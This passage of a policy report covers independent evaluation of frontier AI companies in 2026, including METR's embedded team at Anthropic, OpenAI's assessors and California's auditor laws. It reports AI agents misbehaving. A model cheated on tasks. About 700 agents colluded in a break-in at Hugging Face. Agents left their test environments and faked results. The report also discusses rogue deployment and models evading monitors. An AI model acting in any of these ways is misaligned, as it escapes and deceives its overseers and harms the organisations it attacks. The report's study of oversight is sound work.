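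Defenders reply that someone has to turn the law into instructions that an engineer can follow. If no committee does it, each vendor's staff will do it in private, and they have more to gain. The standards also remain voluntary, the Commission can refuse to cite a bad one, and a court can still find that a system broke the law. This is a good defence of standards that tell vendors how to measure approval and error rates for different groups and ask them to record the results, but it is much weaker for a standard that sets the acceptable gap between groups.

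The independent experts who chaired the code's drafting also made a judgement about which harms matter most. They required every frontier developer to analyse four risks. A developer must also consider a longer list that includes discrimination and threats to privacy, but it may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk in those areas. This judgement matched the priorities of AI safety more closely than those of AI ethics.

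The EU's AI Office, with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, has drafted a template for assessing how a high-risk AI system might affect people's rights. Anyone can comment on the draft until January 15, 2027. From December 2027, a bank will have to complete the assessment before it starts using AI to judge borrowers, and report the results to a public authority.

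## METR and evaluators placed inside AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit, needs a developer's permission to see its documents and test its models, whereas the EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand both. In its early years, METR tested models on whatever terms the companies offered. Since October 2026, six of its staff have had desks and laptops at Anthropic, which has given up the right to block what they publish.

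METR's team at Anthropic are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as employees. AI companies promote such arrangements as a way to make AI safer without slowing it down.

### Testing models on the companies' terms

METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano ran. The centre hired Beth Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead the team, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. ARC Evals tested an early version of that model and warned that it could not reliably judge whether the released model had dangerous abilities without examining the final version and doing some further training of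 its own.

The team became a separate organisation later that year and took the name METR in December. Some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading companies and would raise the alarm if it found something serious. METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct this. It had tried informal evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which had given it some non-public access and free computing credits. It wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access, but wrote, "We do not yet have such arrangements".

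The misunderstanding mattered because a company could gain a reputation for being overseen without accepting any oversight. Some people online defended Anthropic by saying that no outside body could yet audit it. Others answered that Anthropic could give METR better access and let it publish its findings.

METR was still giving similar warnings in June 2026, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said the two sides had informally agreed to limit this review to confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

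The evaluation also showed how little evaluators can learn from testing a finished model. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

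METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. A later model that misbehaved less might be safer, or might have learned to avoid detection. METR argued that evaluators can't tell which by testing a model before release, and need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

### Reviewing Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already begun to see more of Anthropic's private evidence by reviewing the company's risk reports. The first, in 2025, concerned sabotage, the danger that a model will covertly work against its users. METR (2025) listed the evidence Anthropic relied on, including capability tests, the behaviour of released models and information about safeguards. METR acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

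When Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave METR the full text and other private material. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report and described the differences between its reviews. It also judged Anthropic's redactions by set criteria, such as how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound (METR 2026, full review). The public couldn't read the redacted passages but could learn whether an outsider who had read them thought the redactions were justified.

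In May 2026 METR openly disagreed with Anthropic, which had concluded that there was very little risk from its models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the models had become too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic argued from the survey that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

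METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers.

METR had found a weakness in the argument, but had not found that the model was dangerous. Still, the review is good evidence of METR's independence, because METR criticised Anthropic while depending on it for access. Anthropic gave METR much more access five months later.

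Anthropic's next report, in August, was 186 pages long and covered three kinds of catastrophic risk, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). METR reviewed the sections on misaligned AI and automated research. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reviewed the section on chemical and biological weapons.

### A report on four developers

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR assessment in February and March 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines the danger of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The companies also gave METR private information about how they used and monitored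 AI.

METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to stop. It expected the danger to grow within months.

None of the four companies could block the report, which METR considered a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions.

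METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor important to the main assessment. METR still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

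METR's disclosure lets readers allow for this pressure, but they can't tell how much difference it made. The report avoids comparing the four companies, so it would be little help to a regulator choosing which one to inspect first.

### Finding weaknesses from the inside

METR staff also began testing the systems that companies use to watch their own AI agents. An Anthropic employee proposed the first exercise. One METR researcher spent three weeks on it and found several previously unknown weaknesses, according to METR's list of its publications.

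OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one person, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two evaluators on site and that the evaluators' OpenAI laptops never left the building. The evaluators wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently reveal where it had done so.

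OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness METR and Redwood found that affected safeguards in use. This is some of the clearest evidence that outside evaluators have made an AI company safer, although neither group had checked the fixes.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI exercise began on the day the company disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, METR published proposals for investigating such incidents. It wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers ignored users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

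OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to examine the break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts of what the agents had done. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

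The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. The team had so much material to analyse that it relied heavily on AI tools, even though it described them as often unreliable.

OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover and left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own systems, and its planned remedies. It could also redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

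People argued about whether such an investigation counted as independent. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader objected that the team had used a model to analyse misbehaviour for which the same model was partly responsible. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had provided data from only one week. He added that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website.

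METR's report partly supports the senator. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts the team reviewed dated from July 7 or later. METR stated this limit clearly, so its findings can be reliable for that week, but they can't show how long the agents' misbehaviour had gone on or how far it had spread.

METR is also investigating the incidents in which Claude got into three organisations' systems during security tests. The office of US Rep. Lieu said the incidents had all happened since April.

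### The September promises and the White House accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on September 12 to place independent evaluators inside his company. Altman quickly promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access".

On September 29, President Trump presented a voluntary accord to AI executives at the White House. It encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it.

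The accord led both the leading American companies and a president who generally opposes regulating them to expect outside review. But CNBC noted that nobody had settled who would pay evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. A company could therefore keep its promise with anything from a short test of one model to a permanent team.

The evaluators had to negotiate these details themselves. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open during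 the negotiations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

In its post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The six METR employees have company computers, office space and mostly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

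METR is not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its competitors could leak its designs, but says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when there is a good enough reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

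METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, but not the information itself. An unreasonable redaction could therefore embarrass Anthropic. OpenAI did not face that risk when its evaluators had to keep quiet about what the company had cut.

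This is the highest of three tiers, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is currently in that tier, though Anthropic has said it will consider giving it more access and freedom. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and have publication rights similar to METR's, but they don't have employee-like access.

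Anthropic also set out four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that expertise includes noticing when an evaluation has gone wrong, for instance because a model is pretending to share its developer's aims. SecureBio's present arrangement does not meet the last condition, since Anthropic can stop it from publishing.

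### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI announced its own programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It gave four organisations separate tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise that, depending on the assessment, they would have access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deceptive AI, will send six people for four months. They will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study models'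 inner workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

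OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold or redact it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but may not be able to show all the evidence for them.

| Assessment | What the outsiders could examine | The company's power over the public text |
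|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and private information from four developers | Redact its own information or withdraw silently |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | One model and OpenAI's answers to questions | Approve or block the text |
| Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | Mostly one week of records, over six days on site | Redact non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Most of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute |
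| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Four claims, using agreed models and staff | Redact confidential information, but not for being unfavourable |

Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". The commentator thezvi welcomed the work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but objected that none of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

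OpenAI's relations with its staff may make the evaluators' work harder. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who have heard both accounts may decide it's safer to avoid the evaluators.

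Still, a narrow assessment can be useful if its questions are clear. Apollo's four claims are specific enough that later evidence could prove them wrong, which would be harder with a general judgement that a company's risks are low. But people may hear that outsiders have assessed OpenAI and assume that they looked at everything, much as people once misunderstood METR's role.

### How much assurance do these arrangements give?

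Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. At level 1, auditors examine particular AI systems for a limited time and have to accept much of the developer's information without verifying it. At level 2, they also examine the organisation, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, and they verify more for themselves. At level 3, they have deeper access and rely even less on the developer's word. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

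They published these levels before Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2026 agreements, so placing the agreements on the scale takes some judgement. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fits level 1 at most, because it covered one model and relied partly on OpenAI's answers. The Hugging Face investigation belongs there too, because it went deeper but covered only a single incident over a short period. The Frontier Risk Report had the wide scope of level 2, since it looked at how companies use AI internally, but it fell short of that level because METR could verify too little of what the companies told it.

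OpenAI's new assessments are closest to level 1. They last weeks or months, and each covers an agreed part of the company's work. Apollo's assessment may come near level 2 on its four claims if OpenAI provides full records of internal use.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the best candidate for level 2, because the team can follow the company's work over time, talk to staff and examine its practices as well as its models. It does not reach level 3 because Anthropic withholds some relevant information and METR's access depends on a voluntary agreement rather than a legal right. The team's six people also could not be sure of noticing if a company deliberately hid something from them.

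### Disputes over independence and size

In September, Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025.

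A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture has such business, as Arthur Andersen had with Enron. Anthropic answers that standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and that it is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. A large consultancy has the advantage of being able to supply more people than a small nonprofit. But Accenture would have more to lose by publishing a damaging report, so others will need to check its findings more closely.

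Goodfire's independence is uncertain for a different reason. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had rejected the idea. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like technical help than an audit.

METR also has critics. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has questioned its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR does not accept money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. But several of its staff used to work at the companies, some of its funders have ties to effective altruism, and it gets free access to the models it tests. METR's criticism of Anthropic in May is a partial answer to these concerns, though a sceptic could reply that people with close ties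 can disagree about a survey and still share assumptions about which risks matter.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected to the size of METR's team at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established methods. Krell expects METR's six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

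Krell is right that a favourable report from six people could prove little, since a serious problem might be in files they never opened. But an unfavourable report needs only one well-documented failure to show that something is wrong, even if the team saw only a fraction of the company's work. A small team can also discourage carelessness if staff don't know which records it will read next, as with the random re-checks in Gujarat.

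The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable too, because some of the information an evaluator needs would also help a competitor. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. These incidents help explain why Anthropic keeps its architecture secret, but they don't justify giving a company control over an evaluator's conclusions.

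### Who has used the findings?

Politicians have used METR's work more visibly than regulators have. Blumenthal cited its Hugging Face report in his letter. He also argued that OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, which the company admitted was harder to monitor, showed the need for mandatory audits like those in his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on September 30 about the break-in and similar incidents.

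Regulators have relied more on information from the companies. Fifteen American states demanded answers from OpenAI before METR's report appeared, as Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) shows. California then sued OpenAI in November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state's complaint says about 700 agents took part in the attack, which matches METR's estimate, but does not name METR as the source. The complaint's claim that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times came from what the company told the state.

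OpenAI has also used the outside investigation in its defence. When California sued the company, an OpenAI spokesperson listed the publication of "detailed technical and independent reports" among the steps it had taken since the break-in, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Evaluators can't prevent a company from using their work this way, which is another reason for them to state plainly what they were not allowed to examine.

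Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can investigate serious AI incidents, compel documents and testimony, and work with groups such as METR. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face break-in had needed OpenAI's consent. Such a body could use METR's expertise without relying on a company to grant access.

There is little public sign that business customers have relied on METR's findings. Much of its recent work concerns unreleased models and how AI companies supervise their own agents, while a bank, for example, wants to know whether the product it is buying will mislead its customers. METR's reports also don't give a pass or fail result that purchasing staff could record. Buyers could still ask a vendor whether the developer of its underlying model lets outside evaluators publish without approval, and what those evaluators were unable to check.

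## American state laws on who may audit AI

METR can examine an AI company's records only with the company's permission. Until 2026, no American state regulated who could audit AI companies. California now has rules for AI auditors, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. New York City had already tried mandatory audits on a smaller scale, for software that helps employers decide whom to hire.

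### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use software to score or rank job applicants. Every year, an independent auditor must test the tool for bias by comparing outcomes by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with poor results can keep using the tool, although publishing them might invite a discrimination lawsuit.

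For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers for these audits, as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 40% and a written test 20%, the law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't count for more than every other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies and don't have to explain their decision to anyone. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided it is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

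New York City did little to check whether companies were complying. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know why they were rejected. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, about three-quarters of their calls didn't reach the right department.

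A law on frontier AI should be easier to enforce in one respect, because the developers are few and well known. But New York's experience suggests that companies shouldn't be allowed to decide whether they need an audit.

### From regulatory markets to a bill

Several of the newer state measures are based on the idea of "regulatory markets" for AI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea in 2019. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

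Under their proposal, a government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators that can show they would meet it. Every car company must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients have too many accidents.

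The companies still choose and pay the regulator, like the polluting plants in Gujarat, so they may look for a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to measure the results and punish leniency. That could work for car accidents, which are common enough for a government to count. It is much harder for rare catastrophes, because governments would have as little experience of them as insurers do.

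Fathom, a nonprofit co-founded by Andrew Freedman, took the idea to state legislatures. It calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's emergency office. It also protects whistleblowers and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). But SB 53 does not require an outsider to check what developers say, even though an expert panel recommended independent evaluation in June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists Hadfield among the reviewers of the panel's draft.

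### What Fathom gave up to pass SB 813

Fathom sponsored SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the official summaries of each version, which show how much the bill changed.

In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. Each body would have needed a plan for reducing particular dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models that act on their own or copy themselves elsewhere. It could have withdrawn a certificate later. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the developer of a certified model would have received a "rebuttable presumption" that it had taken reasonable care.

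Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's records and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital would normally have to prove that the developer was careless. Under the early version, if the developer had a certificate from a body it had chosen, the court would also have presumed that the developer had been careful. The hospital would have had to overcome that presumption, perhaps with evidence that only the developer held.

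Lawmakers removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill around IVOs and a new state commission. A later California State Assembly analysis describes two levels of standards under that plan, one for obeying the law and one for doing substantially better. IVOs would be "super-auditors" for the higher level. Lawmakers then dropped the commission too and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

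SB 813 gained support as legislators cut it back. The Senate passed the commission version by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026 (FastDemocracy, *SB 813*, 2026). Both committee members who had just voted against it were Republicans (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). On August 30 the Assembly passed the final version by 67 to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0. Democrats held about 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so several Republicans must have voted for it.

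It is hard to know which change won them over. Dropping the commission removed a new public body that conservatives might dislike, but OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in July, which made opposing any safety bill awkward. Company support explains less than it might seem to. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a reprinted Axios story, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, but that OpenAI shifted its position in the week Newsom signed the bills, after the legislature had voted.

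The companies had little reason to object by then. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), says nobody has to hire an IVO to develop or use AI in California. It also sets no safety result that an IVO's clients must achieve. Fathom had won state recognition for the private bodies in Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but without the two requirements that were supposed to make them effective.

### How California's two tiers work

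Newsom signed both bills on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 specifies who may carry out a "covered AI audit", which checks the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 lets auditors with proven expertise apply for the higher status of IVO.

| | Registered AI auditor | IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the status | Anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit from 2029 | Only auditors who want the state to recognise their expertise |
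| What the applicant provides | Contact details, qualifications and a written procedure | Evidence of expertise, proposed tests and proof of independence |
| What happens after misconduct | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the designation |

California's registration rule covers audits that check a company's compliance for a client, so it shouldn't stop an outsider, such as a hacker, from getting past a model's safeguards and publishing the method.

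A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes the duties of registered auditors. They can't check their own earlier work or take an audit if a financial or personal interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also can't assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years. Each report has to cover:

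- the audit's scope, results and limitations
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- how the company should correct any deficiencies
- a signed and dated statement that the auditor complied with the law

The limits on auditors joining companies they audit became weaker during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of finishing its audit, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final version forbids them only from seeking or accepting a job while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward therefore has a reason to please the company. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the independence and reporting requirements because the state's accountancy board already regulates them.

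SB 813 lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses if the fee is a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result. These conditions prevent a company from paying more for a favourable report, but not from choosing a different IVO next year. The agency will also have to decide how to treat help other than fees. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) gives the example of METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in with free credits from OpenAI. Banning such help could exclude a nonprofit that refuses fees, but allowing it could leave the evaluator dependent on the company.

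IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding. If they redact a report, they generally have to describe what kind of information is missing and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state can end an IVO's designation for failures such as misleading reports, conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. To write the detailed criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which gives safety researchers a direct way to influence the rules.

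SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where it can by accepting suitable audits done for other purposes. Mondaq mentions ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 as possible examples but cautions that acceptance won't be automatic. ISO/IEC 42001 alone would not be enough to judge a model's risks.

Both laws gave the state plenty of time, but Newsom soon shortened it with Executive Order N-9-26. The order, signed on September 18, moved the deadline for IVO criteria from January 1, 2028 to May 1, 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for the auditor registry, May 1 and December 1, 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives only December for the registry and links the May date to IVOs, so December is probably right. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins on January 1, 2029.

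The state will also need staff. The Government Operations Agency estimated that a 2025 draft of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Registration fees can cover some of this, but high fees would be hardest on the small nonprofits that now do much of the evaluation.

### Does voluntary verification protect the public or the companies?

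As with AIUC-1, a company could have only its safest product checked and let the result reassure customers about the rest. SB 813 requires the state to say on its website that it isn't endorsing any AI system, but a purchasing officer who sees that a state-approved body did the audit may never read the disclaimer.

The final law gives companies less protection in court than this suggests. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. In the hospital's lawsuit, the developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditors never tested whether the agent might delete records. If the auditors had warned about deletions and the developer had done nothing, the audit would give the hospital strong evidence of carelessness.

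According to Mondaq, the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the company's favour. It advises AI companies to decide whether to get one and document the decision, and investors to ask about audits before investing. This could make audits a factor in business decisions without a mandate. However, a company that fears bad results may also follow its lawyers' advice by documenting a decision not to get an audit.

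Some in the industry thought even a voluntary scheme went too far. BSA, a trade association for software companies, said lawmakers should first find out where independent verification is needed. It warned that officially designating IVOs could favour particular tests too early and lead people to expect an IVO where another form of accountability would work better. BSA's members might have to pay for these audits, but the warning is reasonable because evaluators still disagree about how to test for the most serious dangers.

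The best argument for starting with a voluntary law is that the state can't sensibly require companies to hire qualified verifiers before it has decided who is qualified. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework" that will identify safety standards and effective ways to evaluate AI. On this argument, the law's value would depend on whether California later makes verification mandatory. New York City required audits first, and many employers seem to have found a way around them.

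### The November recommendations

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger laws by November 16. Two days after that deadline, Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, presented an 85-page plan in Washington. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that he offered it as a template for federal law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the advisers as Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman.

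They recommend that the state set minimum safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing while they train, develop and release their models. The state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. The testing requirement would restore the duty to hire a verifier, which SB 813 lacks, and the minimum standards would partly provide the public targets that Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

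CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes further proposals. California would:

- consider having officials assign auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own
- shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours
- order an emergency shutdown if a company fails to contain a dangerous model
- limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI
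- extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees

Assigning auditors would address a problem METR has experienced. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. But the recommendation is only to consider the change. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, praised the plan and noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays and selects the IVOs. His comments appear in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of favourable reactions in which Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also says the plan calls for mandatory embedded evaluators. If that became law, evaluators would no longer need an invitation to work inside AI companies.

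The panel suggests funding a public computing service with a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. This could work against the other proposals, because it would make thorough audits more expensive and give any company that can choose the size of its audit another reason to buy a smaller one.

Hadfield helped write recommendations that would expand a system she invented. Her expertise is a good reason to consult her, but lawmakers should also hear from people who doubt that competing private verifiers will stay strict. Freedman, whose organisation sponsored SB 813, called the plan a "full-throated endorsement" of IVOs.

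None of these recommendations is law yet. The legislature returns on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on independent verification and shutdown powers after he takes office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier AI, wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers so that California acts sooner.

### What other states require

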